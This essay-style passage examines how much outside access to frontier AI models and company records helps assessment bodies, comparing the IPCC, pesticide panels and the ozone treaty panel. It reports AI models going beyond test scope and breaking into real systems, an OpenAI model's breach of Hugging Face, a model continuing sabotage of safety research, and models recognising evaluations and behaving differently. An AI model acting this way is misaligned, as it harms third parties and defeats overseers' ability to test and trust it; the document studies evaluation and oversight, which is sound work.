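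Judging corporate responsibility requires records of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided between May and July, which METR had no remit to examine. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings. That conclusion is not neutral evidence, since a company may prefer discussing its model's behaviour to discussing its managers' decisions. In its press release, the Panel did call the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but it gave more weight to the concern about training.

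Staff records would also be relevant to liability, because a court has to decide whether a company took reasonable care. The Panel says in its brief that applying liability law to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. Company records could help with the first two in a particular case. But the Panel may not recommend policy, so it cannot advise governments on whether to rely on liability or on technical safeguards. It can address the complaint about its own openness by publishing more about how it works.

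### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders gained access to private documents and data at Anthropic without a public emergency to prompt it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, covers the company's models up to the summer. Its argument on misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that existing measures would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models.

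Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed that argument for METR, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

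Anthropic withheld some examples from the public report, and these made the outside reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their overall verdict didn't change because it didn't depend much on monitoring. But as models improve, their limited capability offers less protection and monitoring has to provide more, so the weakness could matter more for later models. An author who knew only the public report would have reached the same conclusion about the summer's models, but might have been too confident about the next ones.

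Jurkovic and colleagues obtained this result with modest access. They read a document, not training logs or the model itself, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. An assessment body without a laboratory could learn something the same way if a developer agreed to show it the internal version.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company checked the text. But when a company can veto a review, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever suppressed an unfavourable one. The terms were better for the review of automated research that METR published on 5 November, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the review's findings depended on the removed material.

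METR had also reviewed earlier Anthropic reports with access to non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 edition's case that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It is harder to say how much access contributed here, because a careful reader can find a gap in a published argument without private material.

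METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developers. It assessed a version dated 11 February and another received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one. Anthropic was therefore revising the report during METR's review, though the timing does not prove that METR's comments caused the changes.

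Preparing material for an outside reviewer can itself uncover problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, having found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, and found the fourth incident, from January, in it.

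The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Like METR at OpenAI, Anthropic relied on a model to judge the conduct of similar models, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive. Even so, METR's request had led Anthropic to an incident that its own staff had missed for about seven months. Even an honest system card would have omitted such an incident, because the company did not know about it.

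### Government tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and it had internet access, as was AISI's standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

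Nine out of 43 is 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. The rate is weak evidence about the public models, which have safeguards and do other work. But AISI, an outside body, produced this evidence by running its own test, and published it on 4 August. In October Anthropic and AISI each released an analysis of the model's behaviour, so readers could compare the developer's interpretation with the evaluator's.

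The test also had victims, and AISI no longer leaves the internet connected by default. An assessment body requesting a similar test would need to know how the evaluator planned to contain the model.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results for a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the institute tested before release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That makes good results in such tests harder to trust.

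The figure does not establish that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected a test. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with similar runs in which it does not, or reduce the model's suspicion and see whether its behavior changes. At 96%, few runs without a mention are left for the first comparison. In its August risk report, Anthropic had listed as a limitation of its case that awareness of being tested might be more common than it believed. AISI's result makes that limitation more serious, although it is for a later model.

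UK AISI had access to Mythos 5.2 before its release but published its result only afterwards, on 2 December. Anthropic had announced the model 23 days earlier, on 9 November. But the UN Panel and the Safety Report can now cite the finding like any other public source, and neither needed access to the model.

### How often access changed a conclusion

Excluding the sabotage report, METR and AISI carried out six of these examinations. Five produced a specific finding that was not in the public evidence. In the other, the February review, access may have made little difference. The findings mostly changed the reasons for a conclusion or how much confidence it deserved. In both of its autumn reviews, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low. The largest correction to a public account concerned events at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own report might have supplied part of it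 without METR.

Five out of six is not an estimate of how often access would help an assessment body. The examinations involve only two developers, both of which agreed to them, and Anthropic could have vetoed at least one review. OpenAI opened its records after the breach was already public. Evaluators also choose subjects where they expect to learn something, and tests that find nothing new get less attention. These factors probably make access look more productive than it would be in routine use. But a company with something serious to hide has more reason to refuse access, so the sample may also miss the cases where access would have changed a conclusion most.

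## The climate panel and other scientific bodies as models

OpenAI and Anthropic decided which of their records METR could see and publish. Assessment bodies in other fields also need evidence held by companies or governments, and their rules for using it differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives priority to published research. A joint meeting on pesticide residues, run by two UN agencies, reviews manufacturers' confidential studies, while the International Agency for Research on Cancer relies on publicly available studies. In 2015 and 2016, the cancer agency and the pesticide meeting reached different conclusions about the same weedkiller.

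Some people want the AI bodies to follow a published-evidence rule, basing their assessments only on sources that any reader can obtain. The IPCC comes close to this rule, but its procedures contain an exception that matters for AI.

### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its member governments agree on the scope of each report, elect the scientific leaders and nominate authors. More than a thousand volunteer scientists then write and review the text, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. One working group covers the physical science of climate, another impacts and adaptation, and a third ways to limit climate change.

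IPCC authors do not conduct original research for the reports. The IPCC's procedures (2013) describe their task as synthesizing the available literature. Working groups may commission databases and software to support an assessment, but these must carry a notice that they have not gone through formal IPCC review.

Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they assess the quality of each source themselves. The procedures rule out blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of scientific results, and generally rule out newspapers and magazines.

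The exception covers documents that the public can neither buy nor download. An author who wants to cite one must send a copy to the working group's support staff. The group's co-chairs then show it to any reviewer who asks during the review, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case someone reports an error. The procedures do not entitle readers of the finished report to a copy. The IPCC therefore requires that reviewers can check a source, which is weaker than the published-evidence rule.

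An IPCC report goes through three rounds of review (also described in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks). Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments comment on the second for at least eight weeks, and governments then comment on the summary for policymakers. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The IPCC keeps drafts confidential during the review and later publishes them with the comments and the authors' replies.

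The climate panel's authors also state how sure they are of their findings. The 2007 assessment used three scales, according to the InterAcademy Council. The simplest rated the amount of evidence and the level of agreement among experts. A confidence scale gave the chance that a finding was correct, and "high confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance. A likelihood scale gave the probability of an event, and "very likely" meant more than 90%. Where authors cannot agree, they must record any scientifically valid view that differs from the consensus.

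Government delegates approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the underlying chapters without discussing each line, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. Lead authors can reject a change to the summary that they think contradicts the chapters.

Governments also control the timetable and budget, and this has held up the current round of reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on publication dates. Some countries want all three working group reports published in time for a UN review of climate action that ends in late 2028, while others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported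 on 4 December that governments had agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March.

### The 2010 review

In March 2010, after critics found errors in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the panel's procedures. The best-known error was a statement that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this with a projection that their area would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The cited source was a 2005 report by WWF, an environmental group.

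The review committee could trace how the error survived because the IPCC had published the reviewers' comments and the authors' notes. None of the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft criticised the statement. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out the contradiction, and the authors noted that they had missed it. Another reviewer cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors wrote that they could not get the papers, and they left the statement in. When India's government reviewed the summary, it also asked for the statement to be supported with a reference or deleted.

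The committee blamed the authors for ignoring good comments and for not checking a non-peer-reviewed source carefully enough. It also blamed the review editors for letting them ignore the comments. The source was public, so the published-evidence rule would not have prevented the mistake. But because the comments and sources were public, people could find out what went wrong.

More broadly, the committee found that the working group on impacts had reported high confidence in some statements for which there was little evidence. Some statements were also so vague that they were hard to refute, which made high confidence easy to claim. The committee recommended that all working groups rate the amount of evidence and the level of agreement, and give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence.

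Respondents to the committee's questionnaire were more concerned about line-by-line approval than about any other step. Sessions last several days and commonly end with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and people with stamina. Many respondents also worried that governments would reinterpret findings for political reasons. The committee still thought government support for the findings was worth having, and recommended only that governments send written comments beforehand.

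The IPCC adopted much of the review's advice. By its own account, it set up an executive committee, limited its leaders to one term in a given office and issued new guidance on uncertainty. It also adopted a procedure for correcting errors, which the review had not explicitly recommended. In May 2011, it adopted a conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2011). It rejected the proposal to elect the head of the secretariat and continued to appoint them, in line with UN practice.

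The stricter rules on sources are the change most relevant to the AI bodies. The IPCC agreed to them at a session in Kampala in November 2011, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. Many respondents to the questionnaire had considered blogs, newspaper articles and proprietary data unsuitable. The revised procedures exclude blogs but not proprietary data. The review had also recommended clear labels on unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources, but the revised text puts all sources in one reference list and requires no labels. So readers cannot easily tell which findings depend on a document that only reviewers could see.

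### The case for relying on published evidence

The most practical argument for the published-evidence rule is that it lets people who distrust the authors check their work. These people have the strongest motive to look for mistakes. The InterAcademy Council notes that, after the glacier error came to light, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined the impacts report and concluded that the key findings of the 2007 assessment still stood. That conclusion would have been harder to reach, and less convincing to a sceptic, if the main findings had rested on files that only the authors had read.

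The rule also prevents a supplier of evidence from gaining power over the authors. A company that can withdraw its cooperation may influence a report without requesting any changes. METR's investigators at OpenAI admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting. Authors who use only public sources don't depend on such invitations.

But a developer can also influence a report by choosing what to publish, and the rule does not prevent that. The rule may even make this influence harder to notice, because authors who never see unpublished results cannot warn readers about them. The argument about suppliers is therefore a good reason not to let authors bargain with companies over wording, but a weaker reason to avoid unpublished evidence altogether.

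Another advantage is that every government can examine the same evidence for the findings. Suppose the UN Panel cited a confidential test of a new model. British officials might learn the details from the UK AI Security Institute, while officials in most other countries would have to take the conclusion on trust. IPCC delegates could not seriously approve a summary line by line if they could not find out what supported it.

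The rule gives governments the same evidence in the report, but they still differ in what they know. The UK already tests some models before release, whatever the UN Panel cites. Countries without a testing institute have no comparable source, so they would gain most if an international body could give them reliable information about unreleased models. Their delegates could reasonably prefer a finding they cannot fully check to no finding, provided the report clearly identifies such findings.

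Developers would probably not accept the IPCC's exception for documents that reviewers can see if it were applied to sensitive records. The drafts of the 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments, and a file that any reviewer can request from the co-chairs would not be secret enough for a company worried about its competitors. The exception suits an obscure industry report or a paper awaiting publication much better than training logs.

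The Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed, as Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it sets out its methods, limitations and opposing views. This is sensible in a field where developers and evaluators publish many results on their own websites. A strict version of the IPCC's ban on blogs might exclude some of those results even though anyone can read them.

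### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

The measurements and model outputs behind climate science are largely public, so many research groups can analyse them independently, and all of these groups study the same atmosphere. When climate models disagree about future warming, the spread of their results gives some idea of how uncertain the projection is. The IPCC's working group on physical science reports this spread for that purpose.

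Comparing different AI models does not provide this kind of check. If Claude scores higher than GPT on a test, the gap reflects two different products and reveals little about the uncertainty in either score. A comparable check would need several groups to test the same model under the same conditions. They can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it.

AI models also become unavailable for later study. A climatologist in 2040 will be able to reanalyse the temperature readings of 2026, but outsiders cannot examine the research model that OpenAI deactivated after the breach of Hugging Face. Once a model is gone, even a well-designed published test of it loses much of its value as evidence unless the testers kept full records.

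The speed of change in AI is a further difficulty. The IPCC's normal review periods add up to at least 24 weeks, not counting writing or revision. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would almost triple in that period. The UN Panel had about 17 weeks between its first meeting and its first report. Oweke puts a full IPCC cycle at six to seven years, and notes that the UN Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

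Still, the contrast between open climate science and closed AI research is easy to exaggerate. The InterAcademy Council cites figures showing that peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science in the IPCC's 2001 assessment, but only 59% of those on impacts and 36% of those on limiting climate change. The experts who assessed ways to limit climate change needed company reports, industry journals and energy statistics, so their position was closer to that of the AI bodies than their physical science colleagues' was. The council's report also acknowledges that outsiders find the parameters of complex climate models especially hard to assess, so public data do not guarantee easy checking.

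Governments compile inventories of their own countries' greenhouse gas emissions, much as AI developers test their own models. The IPCC publishes guidelines on how to prepare these inventories but does not measure each country's emissions itself. An AI assessment body could similarly describe what a usable test report should contain, such as the number of runs, the tools available to the model and the safeguards in place. The UN Panel would have to present this as scientific guidance, not as a policy recommendation.

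### What the AI bodies could take from the IPCC

The AI bodies could easily adopt the practice of publishing review comments and replies. Readers of the Safety Report could then see whether its industry reviewers had corrected it selectively. A company that wanted to correct a sentence using confidential data would have to release the data or risk losing the argument. Some companies might comment less as a result. That would be a loss, but it seems worth risking for a report whose subjects are also among its reviewers.

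The IPCC's procedure for correcting errors would also work well for the AI bodies. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which passes it to the current co-chairs and, where needed, to the original authors. If the people involved still disagree after an independent review, the IPCC publishes a statement that the error is contested. This procedure could have dealt quickly with the UN Panel's mistaken percentage for Firefox's security fixes. But the IPCC's version covers only errors that authors could have avoided with the information available at the time, so the AI bodies would need a separate way to update figures that were correct when published but later became outdated.

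Graded confidence may be more useful in AI than in climate science, if authors rate the evidence and the agreement separately. When one developer reports a result on a model that nobody else can test, there may be no disagreement because nobody is in a position to disagree. Authors using the IPCC's scale would still rate the evidence as limited. Giving an outside evaluator access could raise that rating. An evaluator who repeats the test adds more than one who only reads the company's summary, and authors could state in the report which the evaluator did.

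Assigning probabilities to severe harm from AI would be harder. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that the methods used for nuclear plants and aircraft assume that engineers can largely specify in advance how a system might fail. This assumption fits general-purpose AI models poorly because they work in open-ended settings. Better access to models would help estimate some of the missing numbers but would not produce a complete list of possible failures.

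The AI bodies have more reason to leave out line-by-line government approval than any other part of the IPCC's design. It gives governments a stake in the findings, but it takes time and lets them weaken the text. It would also be hard to combine with restricted evidence. Neither AI body uses it now. Oweke recalls that in the negotiations over the UN Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding its administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The IPCC has failed six times to agree on a timetable, which suggests that a body that must report every year benefits in some ways from having no such channel.

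Critics of the IPCC have also long argued that the search for consensus favours cautious estimates. Authors who disagree about an extreme outcome can most easily agree on a moderate one or leave the extreme out. The 2007 projections of sea-level rise, for example, omitted the full effects of changes in ice-sheet flow because the published literature offered no basis for estimating them. The projections were therefore lower than some scientists thought justified.

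The InterAcademy Council's findings show that consensus reports can also overstate danger. The glacier statement was far too alarming, and the Netherlands agency found that the summary on impacts emphasised negative effects more than the full report did. In AI, published evidence probably understates what the newest models can do because it lags behind them, but developers may also publicise impressive results more readily than failures. An assessment body could reduce both problems by reporting the range of expert views alongside the central estimate.

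### Company data and the glyphosate dispute

The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an expert group convened by two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), accepts confidential company evidence. FAO's *Use of JMPR reports and evaluations by registration authorities*, a notice printed in one of the meeting's reports, states that most of the evaluations in that report rest on unpublished data owned by companies. The meeting publishes its summaries and conclusions, but readers cannot necessarily obtain the studies behind them.

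The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, has a different rule, under which its expert groups rely on publicly available evidence. In March 2015 one of these groups classified the widely used weedkiller glyphosate and the insecticides malathion and diazinon as probably carcinogenic to humans.

WHO then arranged for the pesticide meeting to re-examine the three chemicals. According to WHO's *Food safety*, it planned the special session in mid-2015 and published a call for data that October. The session took place in Geneva from 9 to 13 May 2016 (FAO/WHO's official report, *Pesticide residues in food 2016*, 2016). The experts took account of IARC's classification and reviewed many studies on whether the chemicals damage genetic material, WHO (2016) reported.

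| | IARC, March 2015 | Pesticide meeting, May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can glyphosate cause cancer in humans? | Does glyphosate in food pose a cancer risk to the people who eat it? |
| Evidence | Publicly available studies | Published studies and company data |
| Conclusion | Probably carcinogenic | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through the diet |

These conclusions address different questions, though many people thought they contradicted each other. IARC identifies hazards, meaning things that can cause cancer under some circumstances. The pesticide meeting assesses risk, which also depends on the dose and on how people are exposed. WHO describes classifying a hazard as the first step in a risk assessment. A substance may cause cancer in large amounts and still pose little risk in the traces left on bread. The pesticide meeting could not rule out that very high doses of glyphosate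 cause cancer in mice, so its conclusion about food did not mean that the chemical is harmless at every dose.

The difference in questions explains only part of the dispute. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority also considered whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard, and concluded that this was unlikely. It used manufacturers' unpublished studies as well as published ones. The two bodies gave different answers to much the same question, so either the evidence or the way they weighed it must have mattered.

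Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the company data. The European authority looked at glyphosate alone, while IARC also considered commercial products that contain it. The two bodies also had different experts and different criteria for judging animal studies. To measure what the unpublished studies contributed, one group of experts would have to answer the hazard question twice, first from the public evidence and then from all of it. Neither body did this, and outsiders could not do it without the unpublished studies.

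An AI assessment body with privileged access could easily write down a conclusion and a confidence rating based on public evidence, then record any change after seeing the restricted material. Readers would learn how much the conclusion depended on evidence they could not check. Over several reports, governments would also learn whether access was worth the trouble. If the restricted evidence rarely changed a conclusion, they could reasonably decide to do without the access.

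The distinction between hazard and risk also applies to AI. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards showed what the model could do under permissive conditions. The risk to the public also depends on the safeguards, on who uses the model and on how well potential victims defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models must describe how harm would come about, not just measure a model's capability in isolation. An evaluator with access to the model can investigate a hazard, but would also need usage records and evidence from outside the company to estimate the risk. Two assessment bodies could disagree about a model's danger the way IARC and the pesticide meeting did, unless each stated whether it was assessing hazard or risk.

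### Why the pesticide arrangement would not transfer directly

The pesticide meeting can obtain confidential studies partly because manufacturers have already produced them for national regulators, who require evidence that a pesticide is safe before it can be sold. Most countries have no comparable approval system for frontier models, so an AI assessment body that issued a call for data might receive only a system card that was already public, or nothing.

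The arrangement also protects the commercial value of the studies. FAO tells national regulators not to approve a product based on the meeting's evaluation unless the owner of the data has authorised this or the regulators have obtained the data legitimately. A rival manufacturer therefore cannot use the published summary to get its own product approved without paying for the research.

This protection works because much of a safety study's value lies in the approval it helps to secure. A rival gains less from knowing that rats stayed healthy at a certain dose. With an AI developer's training methods, the knowledge itself is valuable, because a competitor that learned about a better method could start using it without anyone's permission, and outsiders might never notice. A rule on the use of data could therefore protect the results of a safety test, but training methods would need to be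 kept secret.

The glyphosate case also gives some reason to doubt that access would settle public arguments. People who distrusted the manufacturers had no more reason to trust a conclusion that drew on their unpublished studies, while those who thought IARC's evidence too narrow could dismiss its classification for leaving those studies out. An AI body would face both complaints. It could answer the first better if it named the restricted sources, described their main limitations and let independent experts examine them, even if it could not publish them in full.

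### Industry experts and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel that advises governments on which substitutes are available and what they cost. The panel gets industry knowledge mainly by having experts from companies that make or use the chemicals serve on it and its committees, alongside people from governments and universities.

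Including industry experts makes sense for the questions the ozone panel has to answer. An academic chemist can say whether a substitute coolant damages the ozone layer, but an engineer from a refrigerator factory is more likely to know whether it will work on the production line. When several companies compete to supply a substitute, their experts can also challenge one another's claims. The drawback is that an expert's employer may profit from a particular answer.

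Staff at AI developers have similar practical knowledge. They could explain which test results are easy to inflate, what records a company normally keeps, or why a model might behave differently inside the company than in its public version. The UN Panel already has some of this expertise, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. This raises questions about independence. The Panel could easily consult more such people informally, as its terms of reference allow.

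However, an engineer's general experience is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular model. Staff usually may not reveal their employer's confidential results, and if they did, their colleagues on a panel could not check them. The IPCC does not accept personal communications of scientific results as sources, and the same rule would suit the AI bodies. An industry expert could tell authors which test to request or which document to look for, but the authors would need the test result or the document itself before citing it.

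## Kinds of access and the questions each can answer

Before an assessment body asks for a test result or a document, it has to work out what access is needed to produce it. The body can't answer its question with too little access, but access beyond what it needs exposes the developer's secrets for no scientific gain, and the developer is more likely to refuse it. Governments can get answers to several of their questions about AI without privileged access to a model, though they may need company records.

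### From the public interface to the weights

Through the public interface, an evaluator sends a model text or files and reads its replies. The developer's safeguards remain in place, including training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block harmful questions or answers. If the model gives no useful answer about a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer.

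A developer can resolve this doubt by turning off the filters and providing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. It may also give the evaluator access to the model's raw reasoning text and to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. All of this is still black-box access, because the evaluator sees only what the model writes.

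Grey-box access lets evaluators see or change a little of what happens inside a model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back. Some developers have also shown evaluators the probability a model gives to each possible next word. Evaluators can then read the chance of a rare one-word answer directly instead of asking the same question thousands of times.

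White-box access covers a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. An evaluator can look for signs of something the model does not write down, or alter the activity partway through and see how the reply changes. Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this and can also copy the model, but evaluators do not need a copy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run their analyses through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

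A developer can offer any of these depths of access before releasing a model. Early access mainly affects when outsiders learn something, and whether they learn it in time to influence the release.

### The three access levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. To clarify this, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining access to the model, access to records and a minimum amount of time.

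| Level | Access to the model | Access to records | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reasoning text, checkpoints, a helpful-only version and control of the filters | Minimal, such as the topics in the training data and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, adding fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Substantial, adding the methods of internal tests and the settings of the released product | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
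| AL3 | White-box, adding all internal activity and full access to the filters | Comprehensive, adding full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues write in their summary that outside reviewers' time has ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The upper figure is doubtful, because they say later in the paper that no company appears to have given evaluators more than 20. Many reviews have been far shorter. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short to reach even AL1, however deeply they could look into the model.

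Real arrangements often mix the levels. At OpenAI, METR's investigators read transcripts that would belong in AL3, but they could not use the model that produced most of them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to begin in early December 2026, in which staff from the non-profit laboratory will work inside OpenAI. They will have access to raw reasoning text, selected internal tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Six weeks is longer than any of the levels requires, but Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so an assessment body could not cite its findings on the models outsiders know least about.

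Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. An assessment body that cites a test should therefore list what the evaluators could do and for how long, since a reader could not tell from "grey-box access" alone whether the evaluators could retrain the model.

### What records add

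Developers collect evidence that no outside test can reproduce. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Outsiders can write their own fixed tests, but only the company can monitor a model during training.

Internal test results can show whether a published score was typical or the best of many attempts. An evaluator with training details can check whether the model had already seen the test questions, which would inflate its score. Incident logs record failures that nobody thought to test for. Aggregated usage data show what customers ask a model to do, without identifying the customers.

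Some useful records would reveal almost no secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI gave METR a statement during one review that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An assessment body could request such a statement about a draft finding without handling confidential files. It would still rely on the company's word, but a false statement on a specific point is riskier for a company than silence.

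### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly saw only inputs and outputs. The paper's central argument is that such tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

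One example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can ask the same questions while posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's internal activity. If they can't, the model has nothing to base political flattery on, which is stronger evidence that it doesn't flatter users this way than any number of even-handed answers.

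*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Such access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works for any kind of model and yields evidence about the system itself rather than its documentation. The paper also claims that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That claim is harder to defend now, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and some behave differently as a result.

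Since 2024, outsiders have gained more access to records and safeguards than to models' internals. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their filters and details of how they worked. METR and Transluce negotiated access to internal documents and transcripts. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. In May, Apollo Research (2026) was still arguing that evaluators needed white-box access to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Apollo would benefit from this access, but developers' own experiments support its argument.

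Casper and colleagues were right that black-box access is insufficient for audits meant to certify a model as safe. But an assessment body needs to know how fast abilities are growing or how common a failure is, and rarely has to certify a model. Black-box tests can often answer those questions well enough.

### Matching questions to access

The table gives the least access needed for a useful answer to each question. AL1 and AL3 refer here only to model access, not to the records or time that go with them.

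| Question | Least access to a model | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are capabilities growing? | Public interface for released models; AL1 for unreleased models and for dangerous abilities that safeguards hide | Internal test results |
| How reliable are the safeguards? | Public interface to find a way round them; AL1 to learn which safeguard failed | Filters' error rates, incident logs |
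| Do models deceive people? | AL1 to find cases; AL3 to check tools that read internal activity | Transcripts from training and internal use |
| How do people misuse models? | None | Aggregated usage data, incident logs |
| How do effects differ between languages? | Public interface | Usage data by language |

The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The AI Security Institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Anyone with a public account can look for a jailbreak, but testers must be able to switch the filters off to find out whether the refusal training or a filter failed.

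Open-weight models need to be tested with their safeguards removed as well as with the safeguards they ship with. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, point out that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but not what it would do after users removed its safeguards through cheap fine-tuning. Outsiders can test this themselves once the weights are public.

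Questions about deception require a wider range of access. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. In related tests, the AI Security Institute found no model that began sabotage unprompted. But when models were given work in which sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Evaluators can get such results by examining what a model writes and does.

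They cannot detect deception that leaves no trace in the text. A classifier trained on examples might detect it by using a model's internal activity to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that outsiders need deeper access to check such a classifier on a closed model. On the scale above, that means AL3, since AL2 does not include internal activity. Until a developer grants AL3 access, an assessment body can report the developer's own accuracy figures but should label them as unchecked.

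Usage data would help more than tests in studying real-world misuse, but the Panel finds no common standard for analysing such data while protecting users' privacy. Developers of open-weight models may have no data to share, since people can run those models on their own computers.

The main shortage in multilingual testing is people who speak the languages. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local kinds of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. An evaluator in Nairobi could test for these problems through the public interface, and would probably notice failures that an English-speaking team with full white-box access would miss.

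### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose governments want to know how often an AI agent breaks an explicit instruction, such as an order not to change any file outside one folder. An evaluator gives the agent 300 tasks with such instructions and sees no violations. The true rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily not occur in 300 tasks.

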